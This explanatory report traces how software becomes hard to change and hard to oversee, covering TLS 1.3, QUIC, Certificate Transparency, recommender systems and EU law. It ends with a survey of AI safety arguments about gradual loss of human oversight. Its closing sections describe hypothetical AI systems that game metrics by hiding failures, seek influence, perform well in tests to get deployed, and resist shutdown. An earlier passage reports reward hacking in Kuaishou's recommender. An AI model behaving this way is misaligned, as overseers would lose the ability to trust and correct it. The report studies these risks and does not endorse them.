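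Adam Langley of Google estimates on the blog ImperialViolet (2018) that misbehaving proxies delayed TLS 1.3 by more than a year. Chrome and Firefox enabled the disguised version for everyone in 2018, and TLS 1.3's share of connections at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, rose from 0.06% to 5–6%. The encryption was as strong as planned, but the old way of announcing versions is probably beyond repair, and the revised standard, *RFC 9846* (Rescorla, 2026), still includes the disguise.

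### Keeping a protocol changeable

Langley compares an unused option in a protocol to a door hinge that rusts shut because nobody opens the door. *Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility* (Benjamin, 2020) describes a way to prevent this. The browser adds meaningless values, picked at random from a reserved set, to the lists of options it offers. Servers should ignore these values, and a faulty server that doesn't will fail at once, ideally while its makers are still testing it rather than years later, when thousands of companies have installed it.

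GREASE can miss faults triggered by one particular value. *Additional TLS 1.3 results from Chrome* (Benjamin, 2017) reported that the web pages for controlling some Canon printers had stopped working. The printers' encryption library used the number 40 for an experimental feature, and the TLS 1.3 draft used 40 for something else. The library might have ignored every random GREASE value and still failed on 40. The designers of TLS 1.3 switched to a different number.

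*Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* (RFC 9170; Thomson and Pauly, 2021) argues that only regular, real use reliably keeps a protocol changeable, and that GREASE is a superficial imitation of such use. Email programs constantly receive header fields they don't recognise, so adding another rarely causes trouble. By contrast, engineers could not widely deploy TCP Fast Open, a way to start connections faster, even though very few network paths failed to handle it.

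Thomson and Pauly also describe a case in which engineers reversed ossification. The domain name system (DNS) translates website names into numerical addresses. Some DNS servers mishandled a mechanism for adding new features, and for years other software worked around them. Software makers and large operators eventually agreed to remove the workaround on 1 February 2019. This took a great deal of coordination, and a small number of outdated servers became unreachable for most users. It helped that most of the network already supported the mechanism and that the organisations involved were willing to let the remaining servers fail.

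### When changeability conflicts with visibility

In 2013, Google began testing a more drastic remedy called QUIC, a protocol meant to replace TCP, which manages the delivery of most data on the internet. Langley, Riddoch and colleagues estimated in *The QUIC Transport Protocol* (2017) that even simple changes to TCP could take a decade or more to spread. QUIC encrypts most of the information that manages a connection, so middleboxes can't read it or come to depend on it.

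Middleboxes such as firewalls can come to rely on even a small readable part of a protocol. In October 2016, Google changed one bit in the part of QUIC that was still readable. One brand of firewall had been using that part to recognise QUIC and block it, which made browsers fall back to TCP. After the change, the firewall let the first packets through and blocked the rest, so browsers started using QUIC and then lost their connections. Google reversed the change, and the manufacturer sent out a fix over the following month. Langley and colleagues concluded that encryption was the only sure way to stop middleboxes from relying on details that were meant to stay changeable.

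Encryption hid information that network operators had used to measure delays and lost data, find faults and detect unusual traffic, as Fairhurst and Perkins (2021) explain in *Considerations around Transport Header Confidentiality*. Some operators had also used it to slow down or block particular services. Encryption hinders both the good and the bad uses, and Fairhurst and Perkins leave open which matters more. The trend has continued with *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026), which specifies a way to hide more of a connection's opening message, including the name of the website.

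QUIC made traffic more opaque to network operators but less opaque to Google. Because Google ran QUIC in its own applications and servers rather than in the operating system, its engineers could record each connection in detail. Those records revealed a ten-year-old bug in how computers regulate their sending speed, and fixing it cut QUIC's retransmissions by about 30%. Whether a system is becoming more opaque therefore depends on who is observing it. Network operators lost some ability to inspect traffic, but QUIC was designed partly to protect users from unwanted inspection.

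### Certificate Transparency

Engineers made another part of web security much more visible in the same period. Browsers decide whether a site is genuine by checking its certificate, in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that an encryption key belongs to that site. Any of the many authorities that browsers trusted could issue a certificate for almost any site, and the site's owner had no reliable way to find out.

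In 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates. Somebody used one to intercept connections to Google, mostly from Iran. The fraud came to light partly because Chrome had Google's own keys built in and warned a user in Iran. Few other sites had that protection.

Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper of Google published the design for Certificate Transparency in 2013. Certificate authorities send certificates to public logs, and each log returns a signed promise to include the certificate within a set time. Browsers check for these promises before trusting a site. The logs use a mathematical structure that lets outsiders detect whether an operator has removed or altered an entry. Site owners, or services they hire, search the logs for certificates they didn't request. An authority can still issue a false certificate,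 but it is much harder to hide.

Chrome introduced the requirement in stages. In 2015 it began requiring logging for "extended validation" certificates, which involve stricter identity checks. That September, Google found in the logs that Symantec, one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec first reported a few improper test certificates, but later found well over 2,000. Google then required Symantec to log every new certificate from June 2016. After further problems, browser makers stopped trusting Symantec's old certificates in 2018. Chrome began requiring logging for all newly issued certificates that April, and Apple followed in October. The desktop version of Firefox began requiring it in 2025.

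Browser makers could compel certificate authorities to do this because a certificate that a major browser rejects is almost useless. They also had a strong motive, since false certificates endangered their users and, in Google's case, its own websites. As with the market access rule for brokers, every authority had to comply, so none lost customers to a less open competitor. Certificates also expire, so Chrome could apply the rule to new ones and wait for the old ones to run out. Microsoft can't do the same with the dates in old Excel files, which don't expire. Certificate Transparency has some drawbacks, such as revealing server names that companies might prefer to keep private. It also depends on a few private companies continuing to enforce it.

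This is good evidence that a system can become easier to inspect after billions of people have come to rely on it. It is weaker evidence that oversight can be recovered once lost, because outsiders had never previously been able to see all certificates.

### Dependence on machine-learning models

In 2015, D. Sculley and colleagues at Google applied the idea of technical debt to machine learning in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. They described entanglement, in which a model combines its inputs so thoroughly that changing one alters how it uses the rest. They summed this up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If a lender's model uses income and postcode to predict defaults, correcting the income data can also change how much weight the model gives to postcode.

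Sculley and colleagues also warned about undeclared consumers, systems that use a model's predictions without the knowledge of the team that maintains it. Those systems may fail when the team improves the model. This is Hyrum's law applied to predictions, and they suggested restricting access so that the team knows who depends on the model. Their third concern was feedback loops, in which a model can influence the data that its developers later use to train it, or two models can influence each other through the behaviour of the people they serve. These effects can build up slowly, and short tests can miss them. The paper drew on engineering experience and did not measure how common these problems were.

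Companies that build on language models have similar difficulties when the models change. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The share of its coding answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around the code. A person could easily delete the marks, but a program that ran each answer automatically would have failed.

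Surveys from 2025 suggest that customers find it easier to change models than suppliers. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, found that 66% of companies had moved to a newer model from the same supplier in the past year, while 11% had changed supplier and 23% had done neither. Andreessen Horowitz, which also invests in AI companies, interviewed technology executives and reported that switching was becoming harder as companies built agents, because they had tuned long sets of instructions to one model. A low rate of switching may also mean customers are satisfied, so these figures are only indirect evidence of coupling.

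Suppliers limit dependence on any one model by retiring old ones. In 2025, Anthropic promised business customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. The company gave about two and a half months for two versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5, and about six months for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026. OpenAI gave developers three months' notice before it removed a preview of GPT-4.5 in July 2025. Users' protests led OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o for paying ChatGPT subscribers in August 2025, but business customers generally have to switch models by the deadline.

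These schedules probably work somewhat like the regular use that Thomson and Pauly recommend. A company that must replace its model every year has good reason to keep tests that compare the old model with the new one. But the supplier sets the timetable. A hospital that has spent six months checking a model's summaries of patient records may not be able to check the replacement equally well in 60 days, and it can't keep the old version unless it runs the model itself. Frequent replacement can therefore reduce ossification while weakening the customer's oversight.

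### What carries over to AI

The history of software supports one part of the argument about AI. As more people build on a system, correcting it tends to get harder, and it can become so hard that nobody does it. That weakens oversight even when everyone can see the fault.

This history doesn't show that systems become more opaque or more autonomous as they become harder to change. The error in Excel is public knowledge, and engineers could measure the failures of TLS 1.3 to a hundredth of a percentage point. Neither system started doing more without human approval. QUIC did become more opaque to network operators, but its designers encrypted it to prevent ossification.

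The comparison with protocols is also imperfect. TLS could change only when thousands of independent organisations updated their equipment, whereas the owner of a hosted AI model can replace it overnight. But problems with a new model may be harder to notice. A rejected TLS connection fails outright, while instructions written for an older model may produce only slightly worse answers with the new one.

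Dependence can also protect oversight. If auditors and customers build their tools around an AI system's activity logs, a developer who wants to remove the logs will face complaints, just as a developer might for fixing a harmless bug that users rely on. But dependence doesn't always prevent a change. In 2017, some companies that inspected their own encrypted traffic wanted TLS 1.3 to keep a way of doing so. Other engineers strongly opposed the feature, and the final standard left it out. The companies had little power to stop the new version because browser makers and large websites could deploy it without their consent.

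## How recommender systems changed, 2006 to 2026

The owner of a recommender system can also change it without anyone else's consent. YouTube or TikTok can replace its video-ranking software overnight, and creators and viewers may never notice. Companies have made such changes repeatedly over twenty years, usually after a test showed that people would watch, click or buy more. They have also used models to automate many of the choices that engineers used to make by hand, which has made it harder to tell why a system recommends a particular item.

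### From star ratings to watch time

In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' ratings 10% more accurately than its own software. It released about 100 million ratings of 17,770 films, and the rules required winners to publish their methods.

One of the most successful methods was matrix factorisation. It gives each customer and each film a short list of numbers, chosen so that this sum comes close to the known ratings:

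predicted rating = overall average + film's adjustment + customer's adjustment + match

Suppose the average rating is 3.6 stars, a film usually gets 0.5 more than that, and a customer usually gives 0.3 less. The match is calculated by multiplying each of the customer's numbers by the film's corresponding number and adding the results. If the customer has 1.0 and −0.5 and the film has 0.4 and 0.2, the match is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, and the predicted rating is 3.6 + 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.3 = 4.1 stars. An engineer could see how much each part contributed, but the numbers behind the match had no labels, so people had to guess what they stood for.

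Outsiders learned a lot about methods from the contest and much less about Netflix's actual service. The 2009 winning entry blended hundreds of models, and Netflix never used the full blend because it thought the extra accuracy wasn't worth the engineering effort. The data was also less anonymous than Netflix had assumed. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that they could single out 99% of the customers in the data using eight ratings and their approximate dates, even if two of the ratings were wrong. Netflix cancelled a second contest in 2010 after a lawsuit and questions from the US Federal Trade Commission. Protecting users made the system harder for outsiders to examine, as encryption did in QUIC.

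In 2012, YouTube changed its recommendations to favour videos that people would spend time watching. They had previously favoured videos that people were likely to click on, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering executive, later wrote that views immediately fell by 20%, and the company accepted the loss. The new target was probably closer to what viewers wanted, but it was harder for outsiders to follow because view counts were public, while only YouTube and a video's owner could see its watch time.

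*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes the next step, a system with two neural networks. The first cut millions of videos down to a few hundred, and the second ranked those by expected watch time. The second network was trained to predict clicks, with each click weighted by the minutes watched afterward. If YouTube shows a video 1,000 times and 20 people each watch it for five minutes, the network learns a value of 100 minutes divided by the 980 showings without a click, or about 0.102. This is close to the true average of 0.1 minutes per showing.

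Engineers still chose the network's inputs, such as how many videos the user had watched from the same channel. They could remove an input and test what changed, but the models had around a billion learned parameters, and nobody could tell from those why one video outranked another. Outsiders got a clear description of the design, but not the data, the full list of inputs or the trained model.

### How the feedback loop works

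All these systems learn from people's responses to an earlier version's recommendations. For example, suppose a site shows someone 100 videos a day, at first half about football and half about cooking. The person clicks on 12% of the football videos and 10% of the cooking videos. Each night, the site sets the next day's mix in proportion to that day's clicks.

On the first day, football gets 6 clicks and cooking gets 5, so football makes up 6/11 of the next day's videos. The ratio of football to cooking then grows by a factor of 1.2 every day.

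| Day | Football's share of the feed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 55% |
| 6 | 71% |
| 11 | 86% |
| 21 | 97% |

The person's taste never changed, but the site counted clicks without allowing for how often it had shown each subject. If it divided clicks by showings, it would estimate click rates of 12% and 10% every day, and the mix would settle at about 55% football. This correction doesn't guarantee variety, because a site designed purely to maximize clicks would then show only football. And if watching football makes the person like it more, it would be hard to tell from the site's records whether the site followed the person's taste or helped create it.

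Minmin Chen and colleagues at Google addressed the first problem in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (2019). They used reinforcement learning, which trains a model to choose actions that increase a total reward over time. Their correction gives more weight to responses to videos that the old system rarely showed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes their simulation with ten items worth 1 to 10 points, in which the old system showed the worst item ten times as often as the best. The new system found the best item with the correction. Without it, the system picked each item in proportion to its value multiplied by how often the old system had shown it, which works out at about 14% of the time for each of the two middle items and under 5% for the best one.

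Chen called the change YouTube's most successful launch in two years, and Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* reported in 2019 that it had raised views by nearly 1%. Engineers are still developing the method. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes a system that, like YouTube's, has to learn from records that an earlier system produced.

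Reinforcement learning made recommendations harder to check as well as harder to explain. An engineer can compare a predicted click with what the user did. If the system recommends a video because it should lead to more viewing next week, the engineer also has to estimate how much the user would have watched without the recommendation. Engineers can estimate this for a large group with a randomised test, but not for one user.

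### Generative recommenders

By the early 2020s, large recommenders used thousands of inputs, most of which engineers had designed by hand. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Zhai, Liao and colleagues (2024) replaced most of these inputs at Meta with a sequence of what each user had seen and done. Their model, HSTU, predicts the user's next action much as a language model predicts the next word.

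In live tests of ranking, HSTU raised Meta's main engagement measure by 12.4% over a system that hundreds of people had refined for years. The old design stopped improving at about 200 billion parameters, while HSTU was still improving at 1.5 trillion. These results gave Meta a strong reason to switch. Outsiders can't tell how much the gain meant to users, because Zhai and colleagues don't say which behaviour they measured. They suggest that needing fewer kinds of data could help privacy. Using fewer kinds of data also leaves engineers with fewer named inputs to remove and test.

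The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes a single model that does the work of several. Older systems retrieve a large set of videos, narrow it down and then rank what is left, with different models at each stage. OneRec gives every video a three-part code, from general to specific. It reads the user's history and generates the codes of the videos to show next. A second model scores the results. It learns how to combine likes, watch time and other signals for each user, which engineers previously did with a formula. Engineers still decide how much each signal counts when they train the scoring model.

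Kuaishou tested OneRec for a week on 5% of the traffic in two apps. By itself, the model only matched the old system. When a scoring model chose among OneRec's suggestions, time spent rose by 0.54% in one app and 1.24% in the other. Kuaishou treats a change of 0.1% as statistically significant, but the stronger argument for OneRec may have been its operating cost, which is 10.6% of the old system's. Kuaishou soon used it for about a quarter of requests.

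The report describes difficulties in choosing a target. When the team rewarded only predicted viewing, time in the app rose by up to 1.8%, but people watched about 15% fewer videos. One training change raised the predicted score by 5.6% but hardly affected how long people stayed. The team attributed this to "slight reward hacking", in which a model raises its score without producing the intended result. OneRec also promoted too many videos from content farms, accounts that mostly repost other people's clips. The engineers reduced the reward for these videos whenever the videos exceeded a set share of the feed, which cut the videos' exposure by 9.59% with no loss of watch time.

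That last result complicates the claim about oversight, because OneRec was harder to explain than the earlier system but, at least in this case, easier to correct. Nobody at Kuaishou could tell why it made a given recommendation, but the team noticed a bad outcome and corrected it with one adjustment, where it had previously needed to patch several stages. Outsiders could neither explain nor correct the system, and they know about the problem only because Kuaishou chose to publish it.

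Generative recommenders had spread to several large platforms by 2026. *OneMall* (2026) extends the approach to Kuaishou's online shopping, and *Generative End-to-end Ad Retrieval at Douyin* (2026) applies it to advertising on TikTok's Chinese sister app. X (2026) says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from its main feed. Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was merging language models with the systems that recommend posts and ads. But the older designs haven't disappeared. By its own description, X still finds, filters and ranks posts in separate stages, and no public figures show how many feeds run on generative models.

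### What experiments on feeds have found

Outsiders can rarely see inside a recommender, so much of the best evidence comes from changing people's feeds and measuring the effects. In the largest such study, done with Meta's cooperation around the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) switched a random half of more than 40,000 consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. On Facebook, the chronological group spent about a fifth less time than those who kept the usual feed (37% more than the average American user, compared with 73% more). The chronological group saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil language. The researchers found no significant effect on polarisation or political knowledge.

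The study's dependence on Meta affects how to read its results. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election that reduced untrustworthy news in the ordinary feed, so the researchers had compared the chronological feed with an unusual version of the algorithm. Michael Wagner, the project's invited observer, thought the research was rigorous but described the arrangement as "independence by permission".

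Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) studied Twitter's algorithm without the company's permission. In February 2023 they recruited about 800 users and used their browsers to collect posts from their normal feeds and the posts they would have seen in chronological order. Of the political posts the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's posts overall, but not its political posts. Ranking by what users said they wanted reduced the anger, but it also removed posts from the other side. The study measured what people saw over a short period, so it can't show whether their views changed.

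A newer experiment did find a change in views. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active US users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used X more. They also became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party allegiance did not detectably change. The algorithm showed more posts from conservatives and activists and fewer from traditional news outlets.

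Switching the algorithm off had little effect on users who already had it. According to the University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, people had begun following accounts that the algorithm showed them and kept following them afterwards. This may help explain why the Facebook study, which only switched the algorithm off, found no effect on attitudes. It also suggests that switching to a chronological feed does not fully remove the algorithm's influence, because the algorithm helped shape which accounts users follow.

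Outsiders can also change a feed without the platform's participation, as Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) did on X. They used a browser extension and a language model to move posts expressing hostility to political opponents up or down in the feeds of 1,256 consenting users. After ten days, users' feelings toward the opposing party had shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale, in the expected direction. However, browser extensions can't change the feeds in most people's phone apps or reveal why the original feed looked as it did.

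### Closed data and published code

During these experiments, ordinary access to platform data got worse. Until early 2023, academics could collect up to 10 million tweets a month for free. Twitter then replaced free access with paid plans. A $100 monthly plan allowed 10,000 tweets, and prices for large customers reportedly started at $42,000 a month.

CrowdTangle let journalists and researchers see which public posts on Facebook and Instagram attracted the most likes, comments and shares. Facebook bought it in 2016, and Meta closed it in August 2024. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, includes some data that CrowdTangle lacked, such as view counts. But researchers have to apply for access, and most news organisations don't qualify. A smaller group therefore has more data, and many people who used to spot problems quickly have lost access.

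Twitter, by contrast, published much of the code behind its main feed in March 2023, along with the weights it gave to different kinds of engagement. One reply was worth 27 likes, or 150 if the poster engaged with it. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted that signs of dislike also had a high weight, so users could improve their feeds by marking posts they didn't want. Readers of the code quickly found labels that identified posts by Elon Musk, Democrats and Republicans. Twitter said it had used the labels only for measurement, and it removed them.

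The 2023 release left out the trained models and the data. Companies also often adjust their weights, so the published ones could soon be out of date. Later releases contained more code but were less informative about ranking. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the roughly 615,000 lines of code that X published in 2025. They worked backwards from the finished feed, checking at each step whether the code ran and whether it depended on something missing.

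They found 13 such gaps. The code had 30 ranking weights, all set to zero by default, with the real values stored elsewhere. The code showed that X's language model, Grok, could label posts as spam or low quality and that filters could act on some of these labels, but not how Grok decided. It also showed that a paid verification badge was an input to the ranking model. In 2023, anyone could read in the code that it multiplied verified authors' scores by 2 or 4. By 2025, the badge's effect was hidden inside the model, and outsiders couldn't tell whether it helped or hurt.

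Bekavac and Mayer also found code in the release that X no longer ran. If they hadn't checked for this, they would have reported mechanisms that no longer affected anyone. Even with a complete release, outsiders can't confirm that the published code is the code in use.

In January 2026, X released a different codebase for a feed that relies almost entirely on a Grok-based model. Musk promised monthly updates, according to PPC Land. The new version lists 15 actions that the model predicts, from liking a post to reporting it. According to the release, X multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results, but the release doesn't include the weights. Leibniz-HBI researcher Gregor Wiedemann told the Science Media Center, a service for journalists, that any political preference would now be in the trained model, where readers of the code can't find it. Leibniz-HBI republished his comments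 in *Code of X's Algorithm Published*.

An update in May 2026 added a small trained model that anyone can run, which the 2023 release had lacked. Researchers can feed it invented histories and see how its rankings change. This is an improvement, although they can't tell how closely the small model resembles the one that serves X's users.

### What European law requires

Since August 2023, the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied to the largest platforms, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. It gives people several ways to examine or avoid a recommender, though each has limits.

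Platforms must explain in plain language the main criteria their systems use and why some matter more than others. They don't have to publish weights or code, so a reader often can't check whether the explanation is accurate. The largest platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict someone's preferences. They can still make the personalised version the default, and most people tend to keep defaults.

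Vetted researchers can request non-public data to study risks to society, such as effects on elections or children's health. The detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. Platforms can ask the authorities to change a request if it would expose trade secrets or weaken security. The law doesn't mention source code, but Bekavac and Mayer see nothing in it that rules out requesting it. Regulators can already demand an explanation of how a recommender works.

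Courts and regulators have begun to enforce these duties. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled against Meta in a case brought by Bits of Freedom, a small Dutch digital rights group. Meta's apps kept returning users to the personalised feed after they had chosen a chronological one. The court ordered Meta to let Dutch users keep their choice, and Meta appealed. The case shows that a platform can offer the option the law requires and still make it inconvenient, and that a small organisation can challenge this.

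In December 2025 the European Commission, which oversees the largest platforms, issued its first fine under the DSA. X was fined €120 million for failing to give researchers proper access to data, keeping an inadequate record of advertisements, and selling a verification badge that misled users. The fine punished one of the losses of visibility since 2023, but the decision did not concern how X ranks posts. The European Commission (2026) reports that by February 2026 it had extended its investigation of X's recommender and opened one into the online shop Shein, partly over a lack of transparency. The shopping platform Temu received the next large fine in May, €200 million for not properly assessing the risk of illegal products, according to Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead* (2026). That fine did not concern feeds.

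Cases about ranking itself have moved more slowly. The Commission criticised personalised recommendations, among other features, in its findings about addictive design on TikTok and, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026), on Instagram and Facebook. On 6 November 2026 it added a preliminary finding about TikTok's main feed. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* explains that the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more videos like it the feed recommends, which can be harmful when the subject is sadness or body image. This is the same feedback loop as in the football example. TikTok can respond before the Commission makes a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

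The Commission's most recent finding against Meta, on 3 December 2026, was about scam advertisements. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) criticises Meta for failing to learn from experience, since the risk stayed largely the same over the company's first four annual assessments. This matters for feeds too, because the DSA relies on platforms to assess the risks of their own recommenders, and identifying a risk achieves little if the platform doesn't then reduce it.

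### More opaque, but not harder to change

This history fairly strongly supports the claim that recommenders became more opaque. Companies replaced readable formulas and named inputs with learned models because the models performed better in tests, cost less to run, or both. This didn't require anyone to want secrecy. The clearest comparison is X, where people could read the approximate value of a reply in 2023 but not in 2026, even though the company was still publishing code. But even before these changes, outsiders never had a full view of a large commercial recommender, and the Netflix data described a contest rather than a working service.

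The evidence on autonomy is weaker. Recommenders already chose what to show each user without human approval, so there was little approval to remove. The main change was in design, as models took over deciding which signals matter and how to combine them. People still chose the overall target, as YouTube did in 2012 and Kuaishou did when it limited content farms.

The claim about coupling mostly fails for the owners. Meta, Kuaishou and X all replaced large parts of their recommenders while hundreds of millions of people were using them. Users' dependence is harder to judge. Facebook users spent less time there when researchers removed the algorithm, but that may only mean the feed was less interesting. The lasting effects on X suggest that an algorithm's influence persists after people stop using it, but they don't show that people find it hard to stop.

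Companies also increased visibility and control voluntarily. Since 2023, Bluesky, a smaller competitor of X, has let users choose among feeds that other people build, and in December 2025 Instagram began letting some users see and edit the topics behind their video recommendations. The code X has published is more detailed than anything the DSA requires companies to publish. But X could stop publishing its weights without breaking a promise to any regulator, just as Meta was able to close CrowdTangle. Companies can't withdraw the rights to a feed without profiling and to request data for research, because those rights come from law.

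These rights apply only in the EU, and it is too early to tell whether the ones about data will give researchers what they need. The duty to explain a recommender's main criteria was also easier to satisfy when engineers wrote those criteria down. A company that runs a generative recommender can name its inputs and its target, but it may not know why the model ranks one post above another. To check such a system, regulators will need access to the model that users get so they can test it, for example by changing parts of a user's history and comparing the results.

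## The argument is made about AI, 2019 to 2026

From 2019, several AI safety researchers asked what would happen to human oversight if AI went beyond recommending content and ran companies or police forces. They expected oversight to shrink but disagreed about why. Some blamed the goals that developers train AI to pursue, some blamed competition, and others thought that governments and companies would pay less attention to people they no longer needed.

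### Goals that are easy to measure

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, begins *What failure looks like* (2019) by pointing out that machine learning is good at goals people can measure quickly, such as persuading someone to vote for a candidate. It is much worse at helping that person work out whom to vote for, because people cannot quickly tell whether it has succeeded. Kuaishou had a similar problem when it rewarded only predicted viewing.

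Suppose a police force uses AI to reduce reported crime and make residents feel safer. At first the numbers improve because the streets are safer. As the AI becomes more capable, it finds other ways to improve the numbers, such as discouraging complaints or hiding the force's failures. Officials notice and choose better measures, which works for a while. Christiano thinks these fixes eventually become too complicated for people to make without AI, and that AI also has to learn from something measurable.

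In Christiano's version, oversight fails even if every review step stays in place. People keep checking the results, which keep looking good, but they can no longer judge what they see. He expects no clear moment at which everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for some time. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

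Christiano's second danger is that training might produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. Such a system would score well in tests because doing so gets it deployed, and stricter tests might only teach it to look better behaved. Christiano did not know how common such systems would be. If they became common, many automated systems might fail together in a crisis, or an automated army might ignore a general's order.

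In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined an extreme case of coupling, in which people delegate their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. People could then hardly switch the systems off, because they would have no other way to get the work done and the AI employees could stop them from reversing the decision.

Christiano was describing what failure would look like if it happened, not predicting it. In the comments on the post, he wrote that in the median outcome people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Carl Shulman, another researcher, replied that the halfway stages were unstable. He argued that people with fairly well-behaved AI would use it to build better-behaved AI and to undo harms such as feeds that maximise clicks, while people who had already lost the power to do that would go on to lose nearly all control.

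### Competition between companies

Andrew Critch put more of the blame on competition. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which he published in 2021, tells a story about a "production web" of automated companies. Software that helps managers make decisions becomes good enough to replace them. Companies that use it work faster, and the rest fall behind. The most automated companies trade mainly with one another and stop using ordinary banks, which are too slow, so regulators lose the payment records they relied on. Goods are cheap and plentiful, which makes it hard to prove in court that anyone has been harmed. By the time people agree that the companies are working against them, they depend on those companies for basic needs and can't stop them.

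Critch then tells other versions of the story, all with the same ending. In one version, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In another, the banks keep up by automating themselves, and regulators demand detailed reports. Some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries either follow or become less important.

Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people can take the lead without changing where the group is heading. If competition works like this, persuading one company to be careful achieves little, and changing the rules for all companies may even be easier.

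The stories illustrate this idea but can't test it, because Critch chose the endings. A company whose AI served its shareholders could automate just as fully and compete just as well, so automation alone doesn't explain why the companies turn against people. The stories also depend on the companies' AI having learned goals that differ from what people want, without anyone being able to tell. Critch accepts that competition has sometimes raised standards, and that it works differently across industries.

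Dan Hendrycks offers a more general theory in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection needs variation, inheritance of traits, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI systems can meet all three conditions, since companies build different systems, copy the successful ones and abandon the others. Hendrycks expects the traits that spread to be "selfish", meaning that they increase AI's influence at people's expense, whether or not the AI intends this. An AI told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told not to break it, so it will tend to earn more.

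A system can also be selfish in this sense by being hard to understand. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, gives the example of an AI that helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable successors, so that opacity spreads along with intelligence even though nobody wants the opacity.

Hendrycks also describes how people might stop reviewing an AI's work. They check it carefully at first, but after months or years in which it needs no correction, "oversight will be removed in the name of efficiency". For example, a company may start by giving an AI detailed instructions for writing advertisements. After a year of successful ads, it may just ask for a new campaign, and later it may let the AI spend money and hire staff. Hendrycks calls this story speculative, but writes that companies and countries that resist such trends "will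 simply be outcompeted".

Selection favours whatever the environment rewards, though, and that environment includes buyers and laws. Dogs are friendly to people because people bred the friendly ones. If hospitals refused to buy AI that they couldn't inspect, developers would make more AI that hospitals could inspect. Hendrycks expects competition to make buyers care more about performance. That may be right, but evolutionary theory can't settle it, because it is a claim about buyers and needs evidence about them.

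### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose influence even if every AI system did what its owner asked. They think governments and economies serve people as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice, but more because these institutions have always needed people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders.

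AI could remove companies' and governments' need for people's work. A company that can replace its workers has less reason to fear a strike. A government that taxes AI companies rather than wages has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. An automated police force has no officers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Elections and courts might continue but have less effect.

As evidence, Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which rely on income from oil or similar sources and tend to be less answerable to their citizens. The comparison is useful because researchers can study these states now and AI plays no part in them. It also suggests that the outcome depends on the political institutions a country had before the money arrived. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one.

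Kulveit and colleagues argue that when one institution restrains another, influence also runs the other way. Governments can regulate companies, for example, but tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape both laws and public attitudes. Even a successful remedy can create a new dependence. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people rely heavily on the government instead of on employers, and the government no longer relies on them.

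This worry is broader than the loss of oversight over a particular system. A hospital might supervise its diagnostic AI well in a country where citizens had lost most of their political influence. The two losses are connected because people with little influence would find it harder to get rules passed that require oversight.

### The shared argument

These writers disagree about a good deal, but one can reconstruct a common argument about oversight:

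1. AI becomes cheaper and better at work that people now do or check.
2. Organisations compete for customers, investment or military power.
3. Checking AI's work costs time and money, so an organisation gains by checking less.
4. Organisations that gain in this way grow, and others copy them or shrink.
5. Review by people therefore disappears from most important decisions.
6. People lose the skills, income and alternatives they would need to bring it back.

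The weakest step is from premises 3 and 4 to premise 5. Competitors may gain from removing some review but not from removing all of it, since the last checks they removed would be the ones that prevent the worst losses. A rule that binds every competitor can also take away the advantage, as the market access rule did for US brokers.

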